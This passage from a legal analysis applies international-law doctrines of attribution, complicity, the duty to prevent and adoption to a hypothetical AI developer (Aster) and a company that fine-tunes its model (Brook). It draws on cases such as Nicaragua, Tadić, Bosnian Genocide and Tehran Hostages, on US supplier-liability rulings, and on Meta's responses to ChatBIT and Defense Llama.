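*State Responsibility for Genocide* (Milanovic, 2006) had already argued that the tribunal misread the Nicaragua judgment. The appeal judges thought that the judgment contained only one test of control for people who are not officials. In 2007, the ICJ itself read it as containing two, complete dependence and effective control. If that is right, the tribunal exaggerated the gap it was trying to fill, because a state could already be held responsible under the complete dependence test without having ordered each act.

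The dispute over precedents is more technical, but it weakens the tribunal's case. According to Cassese, Milanovic read Yeager as a case about a state that lets private people do government work and is therefore responsible for what they do, whether or not it controls them. In Loizidou, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for keeping a landowner from her property in northern Cyprus. Milanovic took this to be about whether Turkey's treaty duties applied there. Cassese replied that both courts had in substance attributed conduct to a state without requiring proof of specific orders. But he conceded that in Loizidou the court had inferred Turkey's control over the local authorities from its control of the territory. Turkey occupied that territory with troops, which is quite different from helping a group plan its campaigns.

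The tribunal's other main precedents also give it limited support. A German court had convicted a Bosnian Serb after finding close ties between his side's forces and Belgrade, but it was deciding whether the conflict was international. The ICJ left open whether the overall control test could be used for that purpose. In the Stephens case, the killer belonged to an auxiliary force of Mexico's own army.

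Some of the later practice that Cassese cites gives overall control better support. In 2000 a United Nations working group treated the South Lebanese Army, a militia that ran the Al-Khiam prison, as acting for Israel. The working group relied on evidence of Israeli funding, training, shared intelligence and military coordination, although Israel maintained that the militia also used its own judgement. But the United Nations report on East Timor, which Cassese also counts in favour of overall control, found enough evidence against Indonesia even under the ICJ's strict standards. Neither test was well established in practice. Effective control has more authority because the ICJ decides disputes between states, but that does not make it the better rule.

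The disagreement has continued. A dissenting judge in ICJ (2007) called effective control unsuitable for international crimes, and Rowe (2025), then a law student at Georgetown, argued for adopting overall control as the test for armed groups that states support.

### Keeping proxies at arm's length

The main policy argument against the effective control test is that governments can avoid it too easily. A government can pay and arm a militia and plan its campaign, but take no part in decisions about prisoners. If the militia then kills its prisoners, the killings are not attributable to the government under this test. Cassese thought this especially dangerous with terrorist groups, because a claimant can almost never prove that a state directed a particular attack.

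A state that works this way still bears some responsibility. The United States, for example, owed reparation for arming and training the contras. The ICJ also regards complete dependence as a safeguard against states acting through groups whose independence is "purely fictitious". But the state avoids having the militia's crimes treated as its own, which can save it a great deal of money and disgrace.

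A state that sends an armed group money and rifles but stays out of the planning is not responsible for the group's acts under either test. Overall control, the looser test, can make a state responsible for crimes it did not want. Cassese accepted that the United States was most unlikely to have told the contras to murder or rape, but would still have held it responsible when they did.

The difficulty of proof is the stronger part of the complaint, but courts can deal with it without changing the test. The 2007 dissent argued that the ICJ should have required Serbia to produce unedited documents from its Supreme Defence Council, or drawn inferences more freely. A court could do the same if a developer refused to hand over its messages with a modifier.

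### Russia and the separatists in eastern Ukraine

A claimant can satisfy even the very strict test of complete dependence. In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights used that test, not overall control, to attribute the acts of armed separatists in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions to Russia. It held that the separatists depended completely on Russian military, political and economic support and were de facto organs of the Russian state from 11 May 2014.

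Senior members of the Russian military had held command positions in the separatist groups from the start. Russia gave orders on a range of strategic issues and supplied weapons on a large scale, including the missile system that shot down flight MH17. The Court found that Russia had wholly devised the separatists' strategy and tactics. The lack of such evidence about the contras had been decisive in the Nicaragua case.

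The same facts would probably also have established overall control, since Russia supported the groups and planned their operations. The European Court of Human Rights avoided the dispute between the tests by relying on complete dependence and repeating the 2007 judgment's point about fictitious independence. Its ruling weakens the claim that strict tests always protect states that use proxies, but the evidence was unusually one-sided, and Russia gave no account of its military decisions. A state whose proxies had real influence over strategy might still avoid responsibility.

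The European Court also uses "effective control" to describe a state's hold over territory. Such control helps determine whether the state owes human rights obligations to people there, which is a separate question from whether an armed group's acts are attributable to the state.

### Can people who download a model form an organised group?

The Tadić judges were concerned with armies and militias, but at one point they extended overall control to "any other hierarchically organised group". The thousands of people who download Aster's weights are not such a group, because they have no leader or common plan and most have never heard of one another. A licence may set the same rules for all of them, but it does not give anyone command over the others.

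The strict rule for individuals would therefore apply to these downloaders. Aster would be responsible for a downloader's derivative only if it had given specific instructions for the harmful work or publicly approved of it later. A post by Aster's chief executive urging people to build bolder models would not count as specific instructions, because it would be about as general as Khomeini's speeches.

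A single modifier can still be an organised group. Brook is a company in which managers tell employees what to do, so a court could ask whether Aster has overall control of Brook, even though the question makes no sense for downloaders in general. An online project might also qualify if a few maintainers decide what goes into each release, but a forum where people post their own versions would not.

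In a joint development programme, a committee from both companies might set goals, assign work and agree release dates. Aster would then help with the planning, but equal partners also plan together, and the ICTY distinguished control from cooperation between allies. The programme would come much closer to overall control if Aster set the goals and Brook could not realistically refuse them.

An exclusive partnership is weaker evidence of control than it sounds. If Brook has promised to use only Aster's models, it depends on Aster more than an ordinary customer does, but it might still decide for itself what to build and when to sell it.

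A start-up that Aster funds and shares engineers with could resemble the Bosnian Serb army more closely. Suppose Aster closes its own medical team, Brook hires everyone in it, and Aster keeps paying their salaries and setting their targets. A press release announcing Brook's independence would not have persuaded the Tadić judges. If Aster had only invested in Brook and lent it two engineers who reported to Brook's managers, the case for overall control would be much weaker.

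Certified partner schemes will usually not amount to overall control. Aster might train hundreds of firms, check them against a common standard and let them display a badge. The training and checks are support, and the badge is a sign of association, but Aster is not planning any firm's work. A scheme in which Aster had to approve each product plan and review its progress would be different.

### Aster's engineers at Brook

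In the assistance variant, Aster's engineers give Brook substantial support, and by helping to choose the training examples they arguably help plan one product. But overall control means control of the group as a whole, and Brook otherwise runs its own business. Aster would probably not be responsible for Brook's failure to test the assistant on kidney patients, even under this looser test.

The two tests give different results if Aster is involved for longer. Suppose it funds Brook for a year, its engineers attend the weekly meetings that set Brook's priorities, and it reviews the work at each stage. Brook's managers then decide on their own to skip the kidney tests, and do not tell Aster. Aster directed neither the testing nor the release, so it did not have effective control of the operation that went wrong. But it supported Brook and helped plan and supervise its work, so under the overall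 control test the failure would count as Aster's.

| Aster's part in Brook's work | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and free computing, with no part in planning | No | No |
| Several weeks of technical help on one product | No, unless Aster directed the faulty work | Probably not |
| A year of funding, joint planning and supervision; Brook alone skips the tests | No | Yes |
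| The same, but Aster must approve the launch and does so knowing that the tests are missing | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, Aster could not avoid responsibility by showing that it had told Brook to run the tests, because a state with overall control is responsible even for acts against its instructions. Aster's messages never mentioned kidney patients, but that would not help it much either, because the Tadić judges gave little weight to the absence of orders when the state and the armed group were pursuing the same objectives.

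Because overall control covers the whole group, it would also have the odd result of making Aster responsible for a faulty appointment-booking program that Brook built without any help from Aster. The Tadić judges did not face this problem because the Bosnian Serb army was fighting one war for aims that Belgrade had set, whereas a software firm may have several unrelated products and clients.

A court borrowing the overall control test would probably have to confine it to the programme that Aster helped to plan. The test would then be close to effective control with "operation" defined broadly enough to include training, testing and release. The remaining difference would be that overall control would only require Aster to help plan and supervise the programme, whereas effective control would require Aster to direct it.

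## The Bosnian Genocide judgment: knowing assistance and failure to prevent

In 2007, the ICJ rejected the overall control test, but it also had to decide Bosnia's claims that Serbia had been complicit in the genocide at Srebrenica and had failed to prevent it. The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, by eleven to four that it had not been complicit, and by twelve to three that it had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. Serbia was responsible for its own inaction, although the killings were not its acts. An AI developer could likewise be responsible for failing to prevent harm done by a derivative it did not control, if a law gave it a duty to prevent that harm.

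### Who decided on the killings

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys, most of them between 13 and 16 July. Serbia answered in the case for the conduct of the government in Belgrade, which had supported that army for years. The Court accepted that the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most important operations without this support, but found that they were not completely dependent on Belgrade. The two leaderships had begun to disagree about strategy, which showed that the Bosnian Serbs had some real independence.

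Bosnia also had no proof that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the killings. All indications were that members of the army's main staff had decided on them. Serbia cited a 2002 report by the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation, whose researchers concluded that Belgrade knew about the planned attack on the town but found no evidence that Yugoslav personnel had helped to prepare the executions. A backer can know about an operation without knowing about the crime that follows, which also mattered for the complicity claim.

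The Court found that massive killings had taken place elsewhere in Bosnia, but it was not satisfied that the killers had the intent required for genocide, which is to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group. A case note in *Decisions of International Tribunals* (2007) called the Court too dismissive of the argument that the pattern of atrocities showed this intent. The finding narrowed the rest of the case, because Serbia could not be responsible for complicity in a genocide that Bosnia had not proved, or for failing to prevent it.

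### What Serbia had to know to be complicit

The Genocide Convention, under which Bosnia sued, forbids both genocide and complicity in it. The ICJ took complicity to include providing the means for the crime, and found no substantive difference between this and aid or assistance under Article 16. The court used that article's elements even though the article did not directly cover Serbia's help for an armed group, which gives some support for applying them to companies by analogy.

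Serbia had helped the Bosnian Serb army, and its aid continued during the massacre. The Court had little doubt that the killers relied, at least in part, on resources from that aid. But Bosnia could not prove that Serbia had the necessary knowledge while it was giving the aid. Serbia had to be clearly aware that the massacre was about to start or was under way, and that the killers intended to destroy the group.

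The timing was decisive because the army's leaders settled on killing the men only shortly before they began, and they finished within days. Bosnia could not show conclusively that anyone had told Belgrade of the decision when it was made. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented. He thought the evidence clearly established that Belgrade knew what was coming.

A state can be complicit only through aid it supplies after it becomes aware of the crime, so the money and weapons supplied in the years before July 1995 did not count as complicity. This rule protects a supplier whose customer changes plans without telling it, but it also protects a supplier that avoids asking about those plans.

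### The duty to prevent

Under the ICJ's reading of the Convention, a state's duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as it learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. Serbia therefore could not escape the duty by showing that it did not know for certain that genocide would occur. Once the duty begins, the state must use all means reasonably available to it. It does not have to succeed, but it is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures within its power that might have helped.

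How much a state has to do depends first on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, which the Court said depends partly on geographical distance and the strength of political and other links. A neighbour that pays an army's officers therefore has to do more than a distant country with no contacts there. The Court added that a state may act only in ways that international law permits, so neither country may invade unlawfully to stop the killing.

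A state cannot defend itself by proving that its best efforts would have failed. The Court reasoned that several states might together have prevented a genocide that none of them could have prevented alone. If each could use this defence, none would be obliged to act. However, a state that ignores an obvious danger of genocide breaches this particular duty only if the genocide actually happens.

| | Complicity | Failure to prevent |
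|---|---|---|
| Serbia's conduct | Giving help | Failing to act |
| Knowledge required | Full awareness of the crime and of the killers' intent | Awareness of a serious risk, or good reason to be aware of it |
| Would Serbia's efforts have had to succeed? | Not relevant | No |
| Finding | Not proved | Breach |

On these terms the evidence against Serbia was strong. No other party to the Convention had comparable influence over the Bosnian Serbs. In 1993 the Court had ordered Belgrade to ensure that people under its "control, direction or influence" did not commit genocide. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, went to Belgrade and pressed Milošević to get the Red Cross access to the prisoners. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so.

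The Court concluded that Serbia must have seen a serious risk, even if it could not have foreseen the scale of the massacre. Serbia did not show that it had taken any initiative to stop the massacre, and its claim that it was powerless was hard to reconcile with its known influence over the army.

The judges had to work out most of this duty for themselves. Opinio Juris' *The “Capacity to Influence”, State Responsibility, and the Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (2024) quotes the scholar William Schabas, who found nothing in the drafting debates to show how far the duty was meant to go. Judge Ranjeva, who sat on the case, thought the Court's description of the duty awkward (*Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva*). The Court confined its ruling to genocide. It noted that other treaties contain differently worded duties to prevent, and declined to say whether international law contains a general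 one.

The analogy is limited because capacity to influence affects how much someone must do once a duty exists, but does not create the duty. Serbia had signed a treaty promising to prevent genocide and was also under a court order. Aster has made no such promise about medical software, so a claimant would need to find the duty in a statute, a contract or the law of negligence.

### Why Serbia paid nothing

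Bosnia asked for full compensation, but the ICJ only declared that Serbia had broken its obligation to prevent genocide. The court accepted that Serbia should have tried to stop the massacre. It denied compensation because Bosnia had not shown a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that failure and the injury. Bosnia would have had to show, with enough certainty, that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty, and nobody could show that Mladić would have listened to Serbia.

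Serbia had a duty to try to prevent the genocide even though its efforts might have failed, but because of that same uncertainty it did not have to pay compensation. This makes the duty much less useful to victims than it first appears, since they will seldom be able to prove what an independent wrongdoer would have done under pressure.

The outcome differs from the Corfu Channel case, in which the Court awarded Britain its full claim because Albania had failed to warn ships about the mines. The difference is probably that a warning would have let the ships stay away whatever the minelayers wanted, whereas Serbia could act only by influencing Mladić. A developer's position is more like Albania's if it can switch off a harmful model without the modifier's cooperation, and more like Serbia's if it can only ask the modifier to stop.

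### Does a helper have to intend the wrong?

The text of Article 16 requires only knowledge, while the International Law Commission's commentary also requires intent. The difference matters most for a supplier who knows exactly what a customer will do, does not want it to happen, and keeps supplying for the money, because that supplier meets the condition in the text but probably not the one in the commentary.

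The Commission was cautious because governments give aid through many agencies, and it would be harsh to hold them responsible whenever a recipient diverts the aid. But a knowledge requirement already protects a government that did not know about the diversion. The intent requirement adds protection only for governments that did know, and they have a weaker claim to it.

The ICJ called knowledge the minimum and left open whether an accomplice to genocide must also share the killers' intent. *Declaration of Judge Keith* points out that in many national legal systems, including those of France, Germany, England and Canada, accomplices need only be aware that they are helping the principal commit the offence. These rules support a knowledge test, although they come from criminal law.

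The state practice in the commentary is less helpful. In 1986 Libya held Britain partly responsible for an American bombing raid because the aircraft had used British bases. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. In 1984 Iran accused Britain of giving Iraq aid that included chemical weapons, and Britain denied supplying such weapons. Neither reply depended on whether a state is responsible when it knows its aid will be used for a wrongful act but does not intend that use. A court could narrow the gap by inferring intent when a state keeps supplying aid despite being almost certain it will be used wrongfully, but that would be very close to a knowledge test.

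Two other conditions could matter more to a developer than the dispute over intent. One is that the help must be clearly linked to the wrongful conduct. If Aster's engineers fixed a fault in Brook's billing system, they did not significantly help Brook release untested software.

The other is that the obligation must also bind the helper. Suppose the rules on testing medical software apply only to the company that sells it. Brook breaks them, but Aster would not have broken them by leaving out the same tests on a general-purpose model. A court would have to decide whether to ask if Aster would have owed the duty had it sold the dose assistant itself, or if Aster owes it already. The first question seems closer to the purpose of the rule on assistance, which is to stop a party from doing through somebody else what it may not do itself.

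### Social media, guns and internet access

American courts have ruled on suppliers that know some of their customers are breaking the law. These suppliers are in one respect closer to AI developers than Serbia is, because they are companies. The Supreme Court recently ruled for the suppliers in three cases.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms and had done too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting the attack. The services were open to nearly everyone, and the family did not allege that the group had used them to plan the attack. Continuing to provide a service while knowing in general that the group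 used it showed only that the companies had failed to stop a customer. The Court left open whether a supplier could be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold especially dangerous goods.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers, alleging that they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying drug cartels. A federal statute shields the industry from many lawsuits, so Mexico needed to show that the makers had taken part in the unlawful sales. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), the Supreme Court required "culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". A merchant does not meet that standard just by selling goods knowing that some buyers will misuse them.

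The Court also rejected the argument that gun makers become accomplices whenever they fail to stop an independent dealer from breaking the law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). Again, continuing to supply a product while knowing of its misuse was not enough for liability. But the Court ruled on Mexico's allegations, before any trial, and Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the industry did not get complete immunity.

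The supplier in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) had more specific knowledge. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying accounts used to share music illegally. Cox said its system of warnings and suspensions ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. The record companies replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

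The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. The seven-justice majority held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A claimant can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that it offered a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither. Although Cox knew about particular accounts, continued to serve them and enforced its rules weakly, this did not prove the required intent. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority apparently abandoned an older test, under which knowledge and a material contribution were enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result.

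The majority drew on two earlier cases that are easy to apply to AI. In one, the makers of file-sharing software had marketed it as a tool for copying music and films. In the other, Sony was not liable for selling video recorders that people could use lawfully or unlawfully. A general-purpose base model resembles the video recorder, while a developer that publishes a model and advertises it for making fake prescriptions resembles the file-sharing companies. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* also says the ruling may have implications for generative AI services.

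Each of the three rulings depends on a particular statute, so none sets a general rule of AI liability. They also concern suppliers with a remote relationship to the wrongdoer. Cox could match an account to an internet address, but it could not tell who in a household or coffee shop was using it and had no direct control over what they did. A developer that works with one modifier for weeks knows much more than Cox did.

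The Supreme Court's decision and the Srebrenica judgment differ most on failure to act. The Supreme Court said that contributory liability cannot rest only on knowledge and insufficient action to prevent infringement. The ICJ found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide because Belgrade was aware of a serious risk and did not act. The two results are consistent, because the Genocide Convention contains a duty to prevent and the American copyright statute does not impose one on internet providers. Someone who wants developers to police derivatives should therefore argue for a duty, perhaps in legislation, instead of trying to treat inaction as assistance.

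### When supplying a modifier becomes knowing assistance

Every developer that publishes weights knows that somebody will probably misuse them. This is like the gun makers' general knowledge, and it would also be insufficient under Article 16, because it does not include the circumstances of any particular wrong. Knowing that Brook is building a dose calculator is more specific but still insufficient, because building one is not wrongful. Aster needs to know the facts that make Brook's conduct wrongful, which are that Brook has not properly tested the assistant on kidney patients and is going to sell it anyway.

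The International Law Commission refers to the knowledge of the state organ or agency that gives the aid. By analogy, it would be enough for the engineers helping Brook to know about the missing tests, even if Aster's executives do not. The case for saying that Aster knew would be weaker if only a sales employee in another country had heard a rumour about them.

The form of supply matters because the developer must have the knowledge when it gives the help. Publishing weights is normally a single act. If Aster learns about Brook a year later, that knowledge does not turn the publication into knowing assistance, and Aster gives no new help by leaving Brook with a copy it cannot recall. Its position changes if it then sends Brook a custom update or repairs another training run. A general update that anyone can download is harder to classify. It might improve Brook's assistant, but it would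 help thousands of harmless modifiers in the same way, and Aster's link to the faulty product would usually be weak.

Hosting is a continuing supply because Aster's servers provide each new recommendation. Aster's knowledge on the day of the injury therefore counts, even if it knew nothing when Brook first ordered the fine-tuning. If Aster keeps the service running after a credible report that the assistant ignores kidney disease, it is helping with more knowledge than before. On the stricter reading of Article 16, Aster would still have to intend to facilitate the wrong. Under a rule like the one in the Cox case, it would also not be liable unless it had encouraged the unsafe use or offered a service tailored to it.

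A suspicion that something is wrong would not make Aster a knowing assistant under any of these approaches, but it could trigger a duty to prevent.

### Capacity to influence before and after release

Aster has the most power over its model before release, when it can withhold the weights, strengthen the safety training or publish warnings. But it has no particular influence over Brook, which it may never have heard of, and it cannot know that Brook will skip a test. The duty the ICJ recognised concerned people who were likely to commit a crime that a state had reason to fear. A duty to make a model safer for all its future users would be of a different kind, closer to product safety.

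After release, Aster no longer controls the copies, but it keeps some influence. It can contact Brook, threaten to end the licence, refuse further support, warn clinics or ask a website to remove the derivative. The effect of these measures depends on Aster's relationship with Brook. Brook might ignore a stranger but listen to a company that is about to give it early access to a new model. Aster also has to stay within the law, so it could not hack into Brook's computers to delete the weights.

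On the ICJ's 2007 reasoning about combined efforts, neither a developer nor a website that distributes the derivative could use the other's likely inaction as an excuse for doing nothing, provided each had a duty to act. The developer might say that warning one clinic or withdrawing one licence would be futile, and the website might say the same about taking the derivative down, but together they could perhaps have kept the assistant away from most patients.

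When Aster hosts the assistant, it has much more influence over it than Belgrade had over Mladić, because it can suspend the assistant itself without persuading anyone. It is harder to decide what Aster should have known. The ICJ asked what a state should normally have learned, which does not necessarily require a host to read everything that passes through its servers. But a host that knows it is running a medical product and has unread complaints about wrong doses cannot plausibly say it had no reason to look.

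### Aster's responsibility for its own conduct

In the download variant, Aster first learns about the assistant from the newspaper report on the injured patient. So it did not knowingly assist Brook, and it had no specific warning that could have triggered a duty to protect that patient. After the report, Aster knows that the assistant poses a serious risk to other patients. If the law gives it a duty to act, Aster should at least tell Brook and the clinics what went wrong. It has no obligation to recall the weights, because nobody can.

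The assistance variant depends on what Aster's engineers saw. Suppose they read a message saying that Brook has dropped the kidney tests to save time, and still repair the training run so Brook can launch. Under a knowledge standard, Aster is probably a knowing assistant if the duty to test would have applied to it too. Under the stricter standard, a claimant must also show that the engineers meant to help Brook launch without the tests, for example because Aster wanted a customer success story before a conference.

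If the engineers only noticed that the test schedule looked short, Aster did not knowingly assist. It might still have broken a duty to prevent, since people who worked with Brook every day could easily have asked about it. But if Brook's managers were determined to launch and could have finished the work alone, the patient might win a finding against Aster without recovering any money, as Bosnia did against Serbia.

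The patient has a better chance of compensation for a failure to prevent in the hosting variant. If Aster should have known about the danger a week earlier, suspending the assistant then would have kept it from recommending the dose that caused the injury. Aster could reply that Brook would have moved to another host, but it would need to explain how Brook could have done so within a week. Brook would still be responsible for skipping the tests, and Aster only for leaving the assistant running.

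In the advertising variant, Aster gives no technical help, but its website may bring Brook new customers. According to the International Law Commission, a state that merely incites a wrong is generally not responsible for it unless it also gives concrete support or directs and controls the conduct. Promoting a finished product to clinics looks more like support than a speech does, particularly if Aster keeps the page up after reading the reports of wrong doses. The page could then be a knowing contribution to later sales, though not to the injury that came before the reports. Taking the page down and posting a warning would take almost no effort, so if Aster had a duty to prevent further harm, it would be hard to excuse doing neither.

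## The Tehran hostages and the Chinese military's use of Llama: endorsement and disavowal

The International Court of Justice once held a government responsible for a hostage-taking it had not ordered, because the government backed the captors afterwards and decided to keep the captives. A developer that promotes a derivative of its model might therefore take on more responsibility than it realises, even though praise for a finished product comes too late to count as control over how it was made and cannot have helped cause an earlier injury. In November 2024 Meta disavowed one military derivative of its Llama models and praised another within four days, so its statements are a good test of the rule.

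### Two phases of the hostage crisis

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack lasted about three hours, and no police officer, soldier or official tried to stop it. Other militants seized the American consulates in Tabriz and Shiraz the next day. The United States sued Iran in the International Court of Justice, and Iran did not appear. The court's judgment, *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), is the leading one on when a state adopts other people's acts.

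The Court found that the attack itself was not Iran's act, because there was too little evidence that any state body had told the militants to carry it out. Three days before the attack, Ayatollah Khomeini had called on students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the Court thought this too general to authorise the seizure of an embassy. The militants also claimed the plan as their own. Khomeini reportedly telephoned that evening to congratulate them, but this did not change the fact that they had carried out the attack independently.

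Iran had still breached its own duty to protect the embassy. The Court compared Iran's inaction with its conduct on other occasions. In February 1979 Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the American ambassador from an earlier group of attackers, and on 1 November police had protected the embassy from a large crowd. Two days after the embassy fell, militants invaded the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, and the authorities promptly removed them. Iran therefore had the means to act, and the Court concluded that its failure was more than negligence.

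The second phase began once the militants held the buildings. Iran's foreign minister said that their action had the government's "endorsement and support", and Khomeini forbade officials to meet President Carter's envoys. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property to Iran. The Court held that official approval of the occupation and "the decision to perpetuate" it had made the militants Iran's agents and the continuing occupation an act of the state.

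The International Court of Justice did not separate the effect of the approval from that of the decision, but the decision probably mattered more. Officials had been praising the militants since 5 November, yet the Court dated the new situation from the decree. By then Iran was using the hostages to bargain, and Khomeini could apparently have ended the occupation, since militants in Kermanshah had left when he told them to. According to the Court's summary, the judges held by twelve votes to three that Iran owed reparation.

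### Approval is not adoption

For Article 11 to apply, the International Law Commission requires a state both to acknowledge the conduct and to adopt it as its own. A state can adopt conduct by actions as well as words, but it must do so clearly and unequivocally. Verbal approval is normally not enough, because governments often take sides in international disputes without meaning to accept responsibility for what their side has done.

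Adoption does not require approval either. The Commission notes that a state may accept responsibility for conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regretted. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who tells an injured patient's family "we take full responsibility for this" comes closer to adoption than one who has spent a year praising the faulty product.

The European Court of Human Rights (2020) applied the rule strictly in a murder case. In 2004 an Azerbaijani officer on a NATO-organised English course in Budapest beheaded an Armenian officer with an axe and tried to kill another. Hungary sentenced him to life in prison, and in 2012 sent him home to serve the rest of his sentence. Azerbaijan greeted him as a hero, pardoned and promoted him, and gave him back pay for his years in prison and the use of a flat. A dedicated web page carried official statements glorifying his crimes.

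The judges held, by six votes to one, that Azerbaijan was not responsible for the killing. It had approved and endorsed the crimes but had not met the "very high threshold" for adopting them as its own (Strasbourg Observers, 2020). The judges unanimously held it responsible for its own breach in releasing the murderer, whose sentence it had undertaken to enforce.

The dissenting judge thought the back pay went beyond approval, according to the excerpt on Lexploria. The back pay is hard to explain unless Azerbaijan believed the officer should never have been in prison, but a government can believe that without claiming he was acting for it. *Makuchyan and Minasyan v. Azerbaijan and Hungary*, a 2021 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, defends the majority's distinction between approval and adoption as common sense, while accepting that the bar is arguably too high.

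### Does adoption reach back?

If a state adopts an act, it may also become responsible for what happened before the adoption. This made no difference to Iran, which was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but it mattered in the Lighthouses arbitration. Crete had broken a concession agreement while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire. Greece later acquired the island, endorsed the breach and continued it, and the tribunal held Greece liable for the breach from the start. The International Law Commission sees good reason for this result where the adoption is unequivocal and unqualified, because otherwise nobody might be responsible for the first part of a single continuing act.

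Adoption can also make up for missing proof of control. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires, and Israel later put him on trial. Israel's foreign minister called the captors a "volunteer group". The Commission suggests that where it is doubtful whether a state directed a group, the state's later adoption of the group's conduct can settle whether that conduct counts as the state's. A claimant who cannot prove that Aster directed Brook's work might rely on what Aster did with the assistant afterwards.

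Adoption makes a state responsible only for the part of the conduct it adopts, and only if that part breached an obligation that bound the state when it occurred. By analogy, a developer that adopts a derivative today does not take on the duties a medical software seller had last year.

### ChatBIT and Defense Llama

The Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published on 1 November 2024, described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wrote that they would explore using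 ChatBIT for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some comparable models. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) identifies one of these as Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. This is weak evidence of military value, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Nobody has linked it to an injury, so the case shows how a developer responds to an unwelcome derivative but doesn't show who is liable for harm.

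Other Chinese papers describe using Llama for more than answering questions. Researchers at a state aviation company combined Llama 2 with a second AI system to choose ways of jamming enemy radar, and reported that simulation scores rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Cheung also describes work on Llama for policing and simulated battles.

Meta's public policy director told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users from using the model, or letting others use it, for military purposes, warfare or espionage. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* allows Meta to end the licence of anyone who breaks these terms, and that user must then delete the model.

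These terms may not have applied to ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang say its base was Llama 2, which they date to February 2023. But a dated copy of the licence, Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement 2023* (2023), gives the release date as 18 July 2023, and the model Meta introduced that February was the first Llama. Cheung also calls the base Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. Each version has its own terms, so a court would need to know which one the researchers used to determine what they had agreed to.

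In a second statement, quoted in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), Meta called the alleged role of one "outdated" American model irrelevant, since China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and its companies were releasing open models just as fast. That may be true, but it is an argument that the breach did not matter, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that the use was unauthorised.

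On 4 November Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, praised several partners' "responsible and ethical uses" of Llama. One of them, Scale AI, was fine-tuning the model for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Scale AI announced the resulting model the same day in *Defense Llama* (2024). Meyer doubts that Meta was reacting to the Reuters story, because so many partnerships would have taken more than a few days to arrange.

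Meta endorsed Defense Llama and disavowed ChatBIT, although the two derivatives had similar purposes. Under Article 11 the result is the same for both, because Meta adopted neither. Clegg's post credits the fine-tuning to Scale AI and approves of it, but approval is not enough for adoption. The post is better evidence of what Meta knew. If Scale AI had done something wrongful with Defense Llama, Meta could not claim to be unaware of the model's military purpose, whereas it may have learned of ChatBIT only from journalists.

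The post also did not cover the quality of Scale AI's work. An arms specialist told The Intercept (2024) that the sample output in the company's advertising was "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale AI replied that the image did not represent the real model's output. Whoever was right, Meta had praised the purpose of the work, not any particular decision about how Scale AI trained or tested the model.

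### What a disavowal achieves

Meta's disavowal made very little difference under Article 11, because silence would not have counted as adoption either. A disavowal would matter more for a developer that had sent mixed signals about whether it endorsed a derivative, for instance by featuring the derivative in a newsletter before learning what it was for.

Khomeini's refusal to tell the militants to leave counted against Iran because they would probably have obeyed him. Meta had no such power over the people who held copies of its weights, so ChatBIT's continued existence was not Meta's decision in the way that the hostages' continued captivity was Iran's.

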